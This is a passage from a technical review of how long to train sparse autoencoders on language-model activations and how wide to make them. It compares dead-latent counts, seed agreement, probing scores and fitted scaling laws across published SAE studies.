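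Another option is to wait until the share of dead latents stops changing. Gao and colleagues tracked this share in a GPT-2 SAE with 2 million latents. When they used the auxiliary loss, or initialized the encoder directions to match the decoder directions, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally declined. A share that is still falling is good evidence that training is incomplete.

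A low, steady share of dead latents is much weaker evidence of convergence, because a latent can be active without having a stable direction. In the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on Pythia-70m with *k* = 64, only 0.17% of latents were dead after a billion tokens, but about a third did not reliably reappear in runs with different starting weights.

Changing the training method can also remove dead latents without longer training. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. This brought the number of dead latents close to zero in SAEs trained on only 50 million tokens. With 65,000 latents, that is fewer than 800 tokens per latent.

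### Downstream scores

A researcher who wants an SAE for a particular task could stop training when the score on that task levels off. That score is closer to the dictionary's purpose than the loss is, but many of the standard scores level off very early or don't move steadily in one direction. Ghosh and colleagues also ran standard tests on their SAEs, which were trained on 5 million to 500 million activations. Sparse probing scores were broadly similar at every budget, and the smaller budgets sometimes did better. Feature absorption was often less severe with less data. Automated interpretability scores rose or fell with more data, depending on width and sparsity. One lightly penalised SAE with 16,000 latents scored 0.703 at 5 million activations and 0.712 at 500 million.

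One reason may be that an SAE can score well on these metrics with little learning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares fully trained SAEs with versions that keep either the latents' directions or their activation patterns random. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, which tests whether changing latents changes the model's behaviour as intended. A steady score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE's latents have finished training.

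Interpretability scores can be high even when the subject model is untrained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a GPT-2 network with random weights. A language model could still write descriptions that predicted when many of the latents would activate. However, few of the latents reappeared when they retrained with a different seed, which sets an SAE's random starting weights.

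Gao and colleagues used a more informative score, which tests whether single latents can identify known concepts in 61 classification tasks. On GPT-4 SAEs, this score improved throughout training. A plateau in such a score would suggest that the dictionary is good enough for those concepts, but not that the rest of it has stopped changing.

### Agreement between seeds

If the data determines which dictionary training finds, two SAEs that differ only in their seed should learn similar dictionaries. A common measure of this similarity is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which is the average, over all latents in one dictionary, of each latent's cosine similarity to the closest direction in the other.

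Random dictionaries don't score zero on this measure, since among thousands of random directions some will happen to be close. The average best match between two random dictionaries is a little below

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

which is about 0.19 for 8,192 latents in 512 dimensions. It rises with width, so raw scores slightly favour wider dictionaries.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (ICML 2026), Liu tracked how agreement between seeds develops during training. Liu used a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, with 128-dimensional activations, and calculated a random baseline that matched simulations to within 0.03%. The reconstruction loss settled by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), when agreement was still no better than between random dictionaries. Agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times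 the random baseline.

Agreement therefore took at least 50 times as long as reconstruction. Later epochs repeat the same data, so the improvement came from further training steps, not new examples. This suggests that repeating data can help a dictionary converge, even though it can't supply missing features.

Liu found the same gap in SAEs on three language models, Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M. At layer 21 of Pythia-410M, the SAE widths ranged from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of dimensions the activations use. With enough training, agreement at every width reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline. Agreement had seemed to break down beyond a certain width because the wider SAEs had not trained for long enough.

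High agreement can also be temporary. When Liu resampled dead latents (gave them new weights during training), agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level of runs without resampling. Resampling methods often point dead latents towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Two runs on the same data may pick similar inputs, which would make their dictionaries similar before either has learned much. Agreement is therefore a more reliable stopping rule if it lasts for some time after the last resampling.

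*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar delay. When compute was limited, the loss could appear to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions was within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training raised that similarity, but results on tests of whether the matching latents activate together and have the same function improved more slowly.

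### Seed agreement at larger scale

Studies with more training data also find that agreement keeps rising long after the first hundred million tokens. Lim and colleagues compared three runs with different seeds at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. They labelled a latent stable if it had a close match in both other runs and unstable if it had one in neither. With *k* = 64, the stable share of labelled latents rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at 1 billion.

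Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared across runs. The share of latents that appeared in almost no other run fell early in training and then flattened. It was about 10% at 1 billion tokens and 8% at 10 billion. The share that appeared in almost every run was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) also found that longer training increased the overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds.

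The level of agreement depends heavily on how a match is defined. In all three tests below, a close match means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Study | Width | Tokens per latent | Test | Latents that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | 8,192 | 122,000 | Close decoder match in both other runs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | 61,000 | Close decoder match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
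| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 | 244,000 | One-to-one pairing, close in both encoder and decoder, with one other run | 42% |

The SAEs in the bottom row had the most tokens per latent and the least agreement, though they also differed in model, layer and sparsity. These results don't support a general threshold of tokens per latent above which a dictionary becomes reproducible.

Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs overlapped less. They also reported the 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B mentioned earlier, for SAEs with 131,000 latents. This drop with width seems to conflict with Liu's finding that width stops mattering, but undertraining may explain much of it. Paulo and Belrose kept the training data fixed as they varied width on Pythia-160M, so the wider SAEs had fewer tokens per latent. However, the two studies use different measures, and nobody has yet shown that more training would raise the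 overlap at 131,000 latents to the level of narrower SAEs.

Sparsity also has a strong effect on agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising *k* from 32 to 80 increased the share of latents that almost never reappear from 5% to 12%. In the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained with *k* = 256, only 3% of latents were stable after a billion tokens. Most of the others were dead, but even among live latents only about 16% were stable. Agreement is therefore much more useful for following one configuration over time than for comparing configurations.

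A researcher can also raise agreement between SAEs by changing the method, without training for longer. In the GPT-2 experiments, SAEs with an L1 penalty and about 60 active latents had almost no unstable latents, but their EV was 0.833, compared with 0.892 for TopK. Brzozowski and Chung's constraint raised agreement between TopK SAEs throughout training on Gemma 2 2B.

### How much agreement to expect

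Full agreement is probably an unrealistic target. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, SAEs trained on all of it and on a random fraction of it approach the same directions. One of the proof's assumptions is that only one set of directions minimises the loss. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence against this assumption. Their unstable latents differed from run to run but together occupied much the same low-dimensional part of the activation space.

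Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial data, with a dictionary of 80 ordinary directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary directions in almost every run, but latents for the directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different combinations of directions can describe the same plane, and more training doesn't necessarily favour one of them. Removing unstable latents from the GPT-2 SAEs had little effect on reconstruction, so some lasting disagreement between runs may do little harm.

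Agreement across seeds is still a reasonable sign that a dictionary matches the data. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of SAE on 16 artificial data sets with known directions and found a correlation of 0.90 between this agreement and recovery of the true directions. Recovery fell sharply for larger dictionaries and for data with many rare features. For TopK SAEs on data with equally common features, the average similarity to the true directions fell from 0.98 with about 3,000 latents to 0.18 with about 12,000. Each of these SAEs trained on 5 million vectors, only about 400 per latent at the largest width, so short training may account for part of the decline.

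Most of the language-model studies above probably overstate agreement between seeds. Lim et al., Gerasimov et al. and Paulo et al. all trained every seed on the same data in the same order. Lim et al. point out that this makes dictionaries easier to match, and that their results don't show whether the same latents would appear if the order changed.

In their position paper on feature consistency, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. However, training a second seed doubles the training compute. Lim and colleagues' predictor needs only one run, but it doesn't transfer well between training lengths. When they fitted it at 50 million tokens and used it at 1 billion, it ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 70% of the time, compared with 87% when they fitted it at 1 billion. Another approach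 uses less compute than a second full run: train pairs of narrow SAEs and measure how many times longer agreement takes to level off than the loss does, though that ratio may change with width.

The stopping rule strongly affects how wide a dictionary can be for a given budget. Suppose that waiting for agreement takes ten times as many tokens as waiting for the loss at every width, and that tokens still grow as $n^{0.6}$. The widest dictionary that can be trained to convergence on a fixed SAE training budget is then $10^{1/1.6}$, or 4.2, times narrower. If agreement takes 50 times as many tokens, as it did in Liu's small transformer, it is more than 11 times narrower.

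## Comparing wide undertrained dictionaries with narrow well-trained ones

Few budgets are large enough to train a very wide dictionary to convergence, so the practical choice is usually between a wide dictionary that stops training early and a narrower one that trains for longer. Koriagin and colleagues trained a grid of SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B that includes several pairs with the same SAE compute. They do not compare those pairs, but the comparison can be calculated from their table of the best EV at each width and token budget.

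### Runs of equal compute

SAE compute in this table is width times training tokens.

| SAE compute | Narrower, longer run | EV | Wider, shorter run | EV | Gain from width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 trillion | 16,000 latents, 1.28 billion tokens | 0.6530 | 32,000 latents, 640 million tokens | 0.6803 | 0.0273 |
| 41 trillion | 32,000 latents, 1.28 billion tokens | 0.6810 | 64,000 latents, 640 million tokens | 0.6995 | 0.0185 |
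| 82 trillion | 64,000 latents, 1.28 billion tokens | 0.7030 | 128,000 latents, 640 million tokens | 0.7110 | 0.0080 |

The wider dictionary has the higher EV in all three pairs, but its lead shrinks as the dictionaries get wider. The narrow SAEs had nearly stopped improving. Doubling training from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens raised EV by only 0.0008 at 16,000 latents and 0.0007 at 32,000, compared with 0.0035 at 64,000 and 0.0087 at 128,000.

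The case for width is stronger if every training token needs a fresh activation, because the shorter run also needs half as many activations. In that case, the wider SAE in the last row would take about a third less total compute than the narrower one and still reach a higher EV.

Extra width stops helping when the training run is too short. An SAE with 128,000 latents trained on 128 million tokens reached an EV of 0.6730, while one with 32,000 latents trained on 640 million tokens reached 0.6803 using 25% more SAE compute. To match that compute, the wide SAE would need 160 million tokens, which Koriagin and colleagues did not test. A curve of the form $c - dT^{-b}$ through their results for the three token counts tested at that width gives an EV of about 0.680 at 160 million tokens, so the two SAEs would roughly tie.

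A width between the two would have done better than either. In the next table, values in italics are estimates for the missing runs, taken from the same kind of curve, with one curve for each width. The other values are measurements.

| SAE compute | 16,000 latents | 32,000 latents | 64,000 latents | 128,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 trillion | *0.652* | *0.676* | 0.665 | |
| 20.5 trillion | 0.653 | 0.680 | *0.692* | *0.680* |
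| 41 trillion | | 0.681 | 0.700 | *0.698* |

A parabola through the three best points in each row peaks at about 36,000, 64,000 and 87,000 latents. The matching budgets are about 225, 320 and 470 million tokens, or about 6,200, 5,000 and 5,400 tokens per latent.

These figures are estimates from very few runs. Each measurement is the best of eight runs, one for each buffer size, and the shortest runs are irregular. At 128 million tokens, going from 32,000 to 64,000 latents raised EV by 0.004, and going from 64,000 to 128,000 raised it by 0.008, although the second gain should be smaller. The choice of curve matters less, since using the same exponent of 0.477 at every width changes the best widths by at most about 5%.

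### What the fitted law recommends

The law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to EV gives a different answer. For the budget in the middle row of the table, 20.5 trillion (about 10¹⁸ FLOPs with dense training), it predicts that the best split is 103,000 latents and 199 million tokens. The predicted EV is then 0.690, with limited width lowering it by 0.0345 and limited training by 0.0352. This split uses about 1,900 tokens per latent, and the best ratio is nearly the same at the other two budgets.

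| SAE compute | Best width from the law | Best width from the measured runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 trillion | 65,000 | 36,000 |
| 20.5 trillion | 103,000 | 64,000 |
| 41 trillion | 145,000 | 87,000 |

The dictionaries that the law predicts to be optimal are therefore 1.6 to 1.8 times wider than the measurements support. The next table shows the prediction errors that explain this gap. Each error is the law's predicted EV minus the best measured EV, so a positive number means that the law overestimates EV.

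| Width | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | −0.008 | +0.002 | +0.007 |
| 32,000 | −0.005 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| 64,000 | +0.008 | −0.003 | −0.001 |
| 128,000 | +0.012 | −0.002 | −0.005 |

The law predicts better results than wide SAEs achieve in short runs and narrow SAEs achieve in long ones. This is expected because its formula has no term for the interaction between width and tokens.

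The law fits well by the usual standard, with a typical error of 0.0048 over all 96 runs and below 0.003 for every width at 640 million tokens. But the differences between competing allocations are about as small as these errors. For example, the law predicts that 128,000 latents trained on 128 million tokens will do better than 32,000 latents trained on 640 million by 0.007, and in the actual runs they did worse by 0.007.

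The choice of runs may add to the problem. Only 12 of the 96 runs used fresh activations throughout, so the constants mostly describe SAEs that replayed a buffer, some up to 128 times. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that both undertraining and the steep part of the curves at small buffers contribute to the errors. A law for choosing width would be better fitted to runs near the expected optimum, leaving out the heavily replayed ones.

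Following the law would lower EV only slightly. According to the parabola for the middle row, 103,000 latents would reach an EV of about 0.686, which is 0.005 below the best. Training per latent would change more, dropping from about 5,000 tokens to 1,900.

### Why the exponents differ between studies

Under the law, the best width grows as $C^{0.495}$. In Anthropic's sweep on Claude 3 Sonnet, width grew somewhat faster than training steps, so its exponent was above 0.5. OpenAI's convergence times imply an exponent of about 0.61 for GPT-4, but that describes the widest dictionary that can be trained to convergence on a given compute budget, not the width that gives the lowest loss. The parabolas above give about 0.54, but they cover only a fivefold range of compute.

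Differences in the loss function and training settings could easily produce gaps of this size. Anthropic's loss included the sparsity penalty and let the number of active latents vary, while Koriagin and colleagues held it at 32. Each group also used a single peak learning rate for all widths, which may have held back the widest SAEs. Koriagin and colleagues avoided one known source of bias, because their warm-up and their gradual reduction of *k* from 128 to its final value each take 10% of a run, so even the shortest run completes its schedule.

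The loss exponents differ much more. In Koriagin and colleagues' law, the loss above the floor falls as $C^{-0.24}$ along the frontier, compared with $C^{-0.084}$ in OpenAI's law for GPT-4. Part of the difference may come from the subject models, since Gao and colleagues found that the width exponent worsens as the subject model gets larger. Part comes from the floors, which are 0.24 in one fit and 0.09 in the other.

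Comparing the same range of widths avoids the problem with floors. At *k* = 32, OpenAI's law for converged SAEs has a width exponent of 0.16, compared with 0.49 for the Llama SAEs. Yet increasing the width from 16,000 to 128,000 latents lowers the normalised MSE by about 0.09 on GPT-4 and by 0.067 in the longest Llama runs. Because the smaller exponent goes with the larger gain, researchers should not apply an exponent from one study to another without its floor and constants.

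### Correcting for the looser bottleneck

All of these comparisons use EV, which favours wide dictionaries because they have more latents to choose from. With *k* = 32, doubling the width adds roughly one bit to each of the 32 choices, or 32 bits in total. Adding one more active latent to an SAE with 64,000 latents adds about 11 bits, so doubling the width loosens the bottleneck about as much as adding three active latents.

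The Llama SAEs provide a rough estimate of how much three extra active latents raise EV. With a dictionary of 32,000 latents, EV was 0.680 with 32 active latents and 0.763 in a JumpReLU SAE with about 100. If EV rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of active latents, going from 32 to 35 adds about 0.0065. OpenAI's law for GPT-4 gives almost the same value, 0.006.

| Wider run | Gain over the run with half the width | Gain after the correction |
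|---|---|---|
| 32,000 latents | 0.0273 | about 0.021 |
| 64,000 latents | 0.0185 | about 0.012 |
| 128,000 latents | 0.0080 | about 0.0015 |

The looser bottleneck accounts for less than half of the gain from width in the first two pairs and most of it in the third. Correcting the parabolas for this raises the best ratio from 5,000–6,200 tokens per latent to roughly 8,000. The true correction may be smaller, because the calculation ignores the information an extra active latent adds through how strongly it activates.

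Holding sparsity fixed matters for the same reason. In the cases Anthropic reported in April 2024, dictionaries with half the latents, trained for twice as long, had nearly the same MSE and L1 penalty but 30% fewer active latents. That is a substantial gain by the standards of Anthropic's other runs. For the residual stream of a four-layer model, changing the penalty to reduce the active latents from 82 to 33 raised the normalised MSE from 0.095 to 0.163. At that rate, a 30% reduction in active latents would raise the error by about a quarter, whereas the narrower dictionaries achieved it with an increase of less than 1%.

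This seems to contradict the Llama results, where the wider SAE did better in each equal-compute pair. Anthropic did not give the widths or token counts for these cases, so the wide runs may have used fewer tokens than was optimal. The remark also describes only some of Anthropic's runs, and Anthropic warned that the number of active latents can be unstable in its setup.

Massive activations can make a poor reconstruction look good, but they are less of a concern when comparing widths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports the unexplained variance of several Gemma Scope SAEs over all tokens and over ordinary content tokens alone. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an SAE with 16,384 latents, 42 of them active, left 24.5% of the variance unexplained over all tokens and 30.5% over content tokens. An SAE with 65,536 latents, 38 of them active, left 21.3% and 26.5%. At both widths,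 unexplained variance is about 1.25 times as high over content tokens as over all tokens, so including all tokens inflates explained variance by a similar margin and does not change the ranking.

### Tests that use individual latents

A higher EV is only useful if the latents are better too. Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs on GPT-2 Small generally matched known concepts better with single latents. The wider SAEs' latents also tended to have simpler explanations and to affect fewer of the model's output predictions. These results show that width can help, but they don't cover different ways of splitting a fixed compute budget between width and training tokens.

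The latents of the largest GPT-4 SAE began to match the known concepts in OpenAI's test only after about 10 billion tokens, or about 600 tokens per latent, a quarter of the way through training. A run of the same width that stopped at that point would have used a lot of compute to produce a dictionary that could identify few of those concepts.

chanind-goodfire trained a grid of 12 SAEs, varying both width and training tokens. All were BatchTopK with *k* = 100, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The score measures how well a probe that uses only a few latents ranks positive examples above negative ones, averaged over 113 classification tasks. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

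| Width | 114 million tokens | 227 million | 455 million | 909 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.7853 | 0.7859 | 0.7835 | 0.7847 |
| 131,072 | 0.7895 | 0.7835 | 0.7918 | 0.7783 |
| 524,288 | 0.7775 | 0.7800 | 0.7747 | 0.7812 |

The scores show no trend over a 16-fold range of width and an 8-fold range of training tokens. The grid contains four pairs with equal SAE compute, in which one SAE has four times the width of the other and a quarter of the training tokens. The wider SAE scored higher in two pairs and lower in the other two.

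The scores span 0.017, and the smallest difference the benchmark can reliably detect is 0.028. Any effect of width and training is therefore too small for this test to detect, though there may still be one. The lack of a detectable difference is still surprising, because the SAEs range from about 220 to 28,000 tokens per latent, and probes on the raw activations scored 0.926, which left plenty of room for improvement.

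chanind-goodfire stored the optimiser's averages in 8 bits for all 12 SAEs, which could in principle hide an effect. In separate runs at one width, however, this changed the probing score by only 0.003 compared with full precision.

A second test on the same 12 SAEs, which measured reconstruction error on tokens at the start of a sequence, did find large differences. These tokens have unusually large activations, and the SAEs had not trained on them. The error was 8 to 5,508 times each SAE's error on ordinary tokens, and this ratio generally rose with both width and training. The 8-bit averages make the problem much worse, but it also appears in full precision, where the ratio rose from 2.8 to 17 as width increased from 32,768 to 131,072. Adding latents or training tokens does not make an SAE safer to use on inputs unlike its training data.

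Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, found a similar plateau at the same layer of the same model. They trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on 50 million tokens each. Matryoshka SAEs learn several nested dictionaries of increasing size at once. Increasing the width from 16,384 to 524,288 latents raised the accuracy of single-latent probes by only about 0.6 percentage points.

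The comparison also included Gemma Scope SAEs, which trained for much longer. At 524,288 latents, the Matryoshka SAE had 95 training tokens per latent and scored 0.774, while the Gemma Scope SAE had about 15,000 and scored 0.7735. On RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents alters one attribute without disturbing others, BatchTopK scored 0.748 and Gemma Scope scored 0.756.

The dictionaries differed in design, sparsity and preprocessing as well as training length, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of 160 times more tokens, but they do suggest that the extra training barely changes probing scores. Since agreement between seeds keeps improving long after the first 50 million tokens, a good probing score at 95 tokens per latent is weak evidence that the whole dictionary is fully trained.

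### Whether the plateau comes from the training method

The flat scores might mean that extra width is useless for these tasks or, as Vafaii and colleagues suggest, that standard training learns rare features too slowly to use the extra latents. Under plain gradient descent, a feature present on one token in 10,000 is learned 100 times more slowly than one present on one token in 100. Adam reduces this gap but does not close it. In a simplified setting, they show that the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning speeds under Adam is still at least the square root of the ratio between the feature frequencies, which is 10 in this example.

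Their alternative, BeFOND, rescales the updates so that rare and common features learn at similar rates. It also replaces the encoder with a procedure that refines the set of active latents over several steps, letting latents with overlapping directions compete. With 50 million tokens, its probing accuracy rose from 0.771 at 16,384 latents to 0.789 at 524,288, and its RAVEL score from 0.786 to 0.827.

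If this result holds on other models, no single ratio of tokens to latents can suit every training method. A method that learns rare features from fewer examples would make wide dictionaries useful earlier in training, and the best split would move towards width. But BeFOND uses more compute per token, so training on the same number of tokens takes more compute. The Gemma experiments also don't show how much of the gain comes from learning rare features faster and how much from choosing active latents better.

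With standard methods, most evidence from individual latents gives little reason to widen the dictionary to the point where EV peaks. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that wider SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 1B reconstructed better, but that width had no significant effect on automated interpretability scores. Because the EV peak is flat, a researcher can choose a somewhat narrower dictionary and train each latent for longer with very little loss in reconstruction.

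### Tokens per latent in released dictionaries

Teams that release SAEs for others to use have chosen very different ratios of training tokens to width. The table covers OpenAI's largest SAE, Gemma Scope, and three smaller projects. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* is a release of Matryoshka SAEs for several models. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares the latents of GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes, and *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trains SAEs only on medical text.

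| SAEs | Width | Training tokens | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 16.8 million | 40 billion | 2,400 |
| Gemma Scope | 16,384 | 4 billion | 244,000 |
| Gemma Scope | 65,536 | 8 billion | 122,000 |
| Gemma Scope | 131,072 | 8 billion | 61,000 |
| Gemma Scope | 524,288 | 8 billion | 15,000 |
| Gemma Scope | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 15,000 |
| *a bunch of matryoshka saes* | 32,768 | 750 million | 23,000 |
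| *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* | 768 | 300 million | 391,000 |
| *Resurrecting the Salmon* | 16,384 | 49 million | 3,000 |
| *Resurrecting the Salmon* | 65,536 | 49 million | 750 |

Most of these ratios are far above both the fitted law's optimum of 1,900 tokens per latent and the 5,000 to 6,200 supported by the measured Llama runs. The clearest case is the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs, which have 16,384 latents and were trained on 4 billion tokens. The same SAE compute could have trained about 109,000 latents on 600 million tokens, or 5,500 tokens per latent. This comparison is loose because the optimum comes from one layer of a different model.

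Google DeepMind had good reasons not to minimise the loss for each run. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to study how SAEs of different widths relate when trained on the same data, so they gave every width from 32,768 to 524,288 the same 8 billion tokens. They also stored the activations and shared them between runs with different sparsity settings, so many SAEs could use the activations computed for each additional token. Finally, they were building a public resource for groups that could not afford to train their own SAEs. Such groups will run a released SAE many times, and a narrow SAE takes less compute to run, so extra training at a small width can be worthwhile even when a wider SAE would have a lower loss.

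Lieberum and colleagues also caution that latents in a narrow SAE often split into several more specialised ones in a wider SAE, so the extra latents do not always capture anything new. They think the sparsity penalty may encourage wide SAEs to learn common combinations of features they already have. They leave open whether this makes wide SAEs better or worse for practical tasks.

The Gemma Scope budgets look much less excessive when judged by convergence instead of the compute frontier. OpenAI's SAEs with 65,536 latents took between 2.0 and 7.9 billion tokens to converge, depending on the learning rate, and Gemma Scope used 8 billion at that width. Tokens to convergence grow as $n^{0.6}$, so an SAE with a million latents would need between 11 and 42 billion, and Gemma Scope used 16 billion. The narrow SAEs in the suite have therefore probably converged, but the widest may not have.

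Among the large releases, OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE has the ratio closest to the law's optimum. This is probably a coincidence, because the team stopped when it ran out of compute, and its SAE was more than 100 times wider than any in the Llama study. The SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon* have low ratios, but they were built for medical text, which contains a smaller range of features than general text. Each feature should therefore appear more often, so fewer tokens may be enough.

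Some teams choose widths that are round multiples of the activation dimension. He et al. used 8 and 32 times that dimension for every layer of Llama-3.1 8B, giving 32,768 and 131,072 latents. Using the same widths for every layer makes layers easy to compare, but it doesn't account for how much each layer gains from width.

Gemma Scope 2 offers SAEs with about 16,000, 65,000, 262,000 and 1 million latents. McDougall and colleagues describe only how the training differs from that of the first suite and list no new token budgets, so the ratios of tokens to latents are probably similar to the first suite's. In the model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it*, Google generally recommends the two middle widths.

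## Correcting the fits for dead latents

The ratios in the last table are based on every latent in a dictionary, including dead ones. This makes little difference when nearly all latents are alive, but most latents in a very wide dictionary can be dead. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and counted dead latents over the usual 10 million tokens.

| Width | Dead latents | Alive width |
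|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

The widest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but only about 11 times as many alive latents. The number of alive latents therefore grew roughly as $n^{0.7}$, where $n$ is the total number of latents, and the exponent was almost the same between the first and second SAEs as between the second and third. Going from 4 to 34 million latents added about 29 million latents, but the number alive at the end of training rose by only about 9 million.

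In dense training, a dead latent uses as much compute as a live one. The compute spent on the widest SAE could have trained a dictionary of 11.7 million latents on 2.9 times as many tokens.

Other SAEs had far fewer dead latents. With Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, less than 1% of latents were dead by the same definition. The example runs had 131,072 latents and used transformers with one or four layers. Templeton and colleagues followed essentially the same recipe on Claude 3 Sonnet a month later and had far more dead latents, so a recipe that prevents them in small models may not work in a large one. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 had 7% dead, which left more live latents than Anthropic's SAE of twice the width. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could be dead without countermeasures.

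### The effect on the fitted exponents

A short calculation, which none of these papers makes, shows what dead latents can do to a sweep. Suppose that width lowers the loss only through the latents that are alive:

$$L = E + A\,n_{\text{alive}}^{-a} + B\,T^{-b}$$

If alive width grows as $n^{0.7}$, the loss from limited width falls as $n^{-0.7a}$. Fitting the loss against total width therefore gives an exponent of 0.7*a* instead of *a*, and the formula for the best split then gives a recommended width that grows as $C^{b/(0.7a+b)}$. The table uses *a* = *b* = 0.48, close to the values for the Llama SAEs, and shows the effect of a budget 1,000 times larger.

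| | All latents alive | Alive width grows as $n^{0.7}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted width exponent | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Growth of the best width | $C^{0.50}$ | $C^{0.59}$ |
| Best width | 32 times | 58 times |
| Alive width | 32 times | 17 times |
| Training tokens | 32 times | 17 times |
| Remaining loss above the floor | 19% | 26% |

The fit recommends more width even though each added latent is worth less, because the two loss terms have to stay in balance.

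The larger figure is right if latents keep dying at the same rate in the final run. If the researcher fixes the problem after the sweep, using that figure would make the final dictionary almost twice as wide as it should be, and it would train on about half as many tokens as it should.

The opposite error can occur when a sweep stops at widths where few latents are dead. In the Sonnet SAEs, the dead share rose from 2% at 1 million latents to 35% at 4 million. Fitting only the runs up to 1 million would have given an exponent almost unaffected by dead latents and too low a predicted loss for the 34-million-latent run. With *a* = 0.48, a dead share of 65% raises the loss from limited width by about two-thirds.

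A rising share of dead latents could also help explain why Anthropic's sweep favoured width. If the share rose with width during the sweep, as it did across the three final SAEs, the best width would appear to grow faster than the best number of steps even if *a* and *b* were equal.

### Short runs and rare latents

The share of dead latents also depends on how long an SAE trains. If it spikes early and then declines, as it did in OpenAI's GPT-2 SAE, a short run in a sweep can have many more dead latents than a long run of the same width.

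To include this effect, suppose that alive width grows as $n^{\alpha}T^{\beta}$. Repeating the calculation with compute proportional to *nT* gives

$$n^* \propto C^{\,p}, \qquad p = \frac{b - a\beta}{b + a(\alpha - \beta)}$$

as long as α is larger than β. With α = 0.7 and β = 0, *p* is 0.59 as before. With β = 0.2, which means that ten times as many tokens raise alive width by 58%, *p* is 0.53. Longer training now helps in two ways, by improving live latents and by reviving dead ones, so the best split moves back towards tokens.

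Extra width helped the Llama SAEs less in short runs, and the additive formula for EV can't represent this. Dead latents may also be one reason for the pattern, but slow learning by live latents would produce it too.

The 10-million-token convention causes a separate error, because it counts some rare but working latents as dead. For a latent that activates on a fraction *p* of tokens, the chance of this with a window of *W* tokens is about $e^{-pW}$:

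| How often the latent activates | 100,000-token window | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 tokens | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Once in 1 million | 90% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Once in 10 million | 99% | 37% | almost 0 |
| Once in 100 million | 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

Wide dictionaries are the most likely to contain such rare latents, so the usual window can exaggerate how fast the dead share rises with width. With 300 active latents per token, the average latent in the 34-million dictionary would activate about 89 times in 10 million tokens. Only latents far rarer than average are at risk of being miscounted as dead, but such errors could still account for some of the 65%.

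Dead shares from studies with different windows are not directly comparable. A researcher can check for rare latents by counting again with a longer window. If the dead share drops substantially, many of the "dead" latents were just rarely active.

### How the sparsity penalty kills latents

In February 2024, Anthropic proposed an explanation for why most latents in its earlier, very wide SAEs activated extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had replicated the earlier work and found that these latents had almost identical encoder directions, even across seeds. Their decoder directions looked random, which suggests that the latents had learned nothing.

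In Anthropic's account, the L1 penalty switches these latents off before they acquire a useful direction. A latent starts with a random direction, so activating it usually does little to improve the reconstruction but always adds to the penalty. Each time it activates, the gradient makes it less likely to activate again. Its encoder weights shrink towards zero on most neurons.

The remaining weights are on weakly active neurons. Because the SAE subtracts an offset from its input, these neurons contribute a nearly constant value, and the weights on them act as an extra negative bias. This would explain why the encoder directions of the failed latents are so similar.

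Later experiments support the idea that the penalty can kill latents. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained L1 SAEs on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, using starting weights that left no latents dead. At the strongest of four penalties, about 80% of the latents died during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had no trouble with dead latents in L1 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's artificial data, as long as they raised the penalty gradually from zero. This gives each latent time to learn a direction before the penalty becomes strong.

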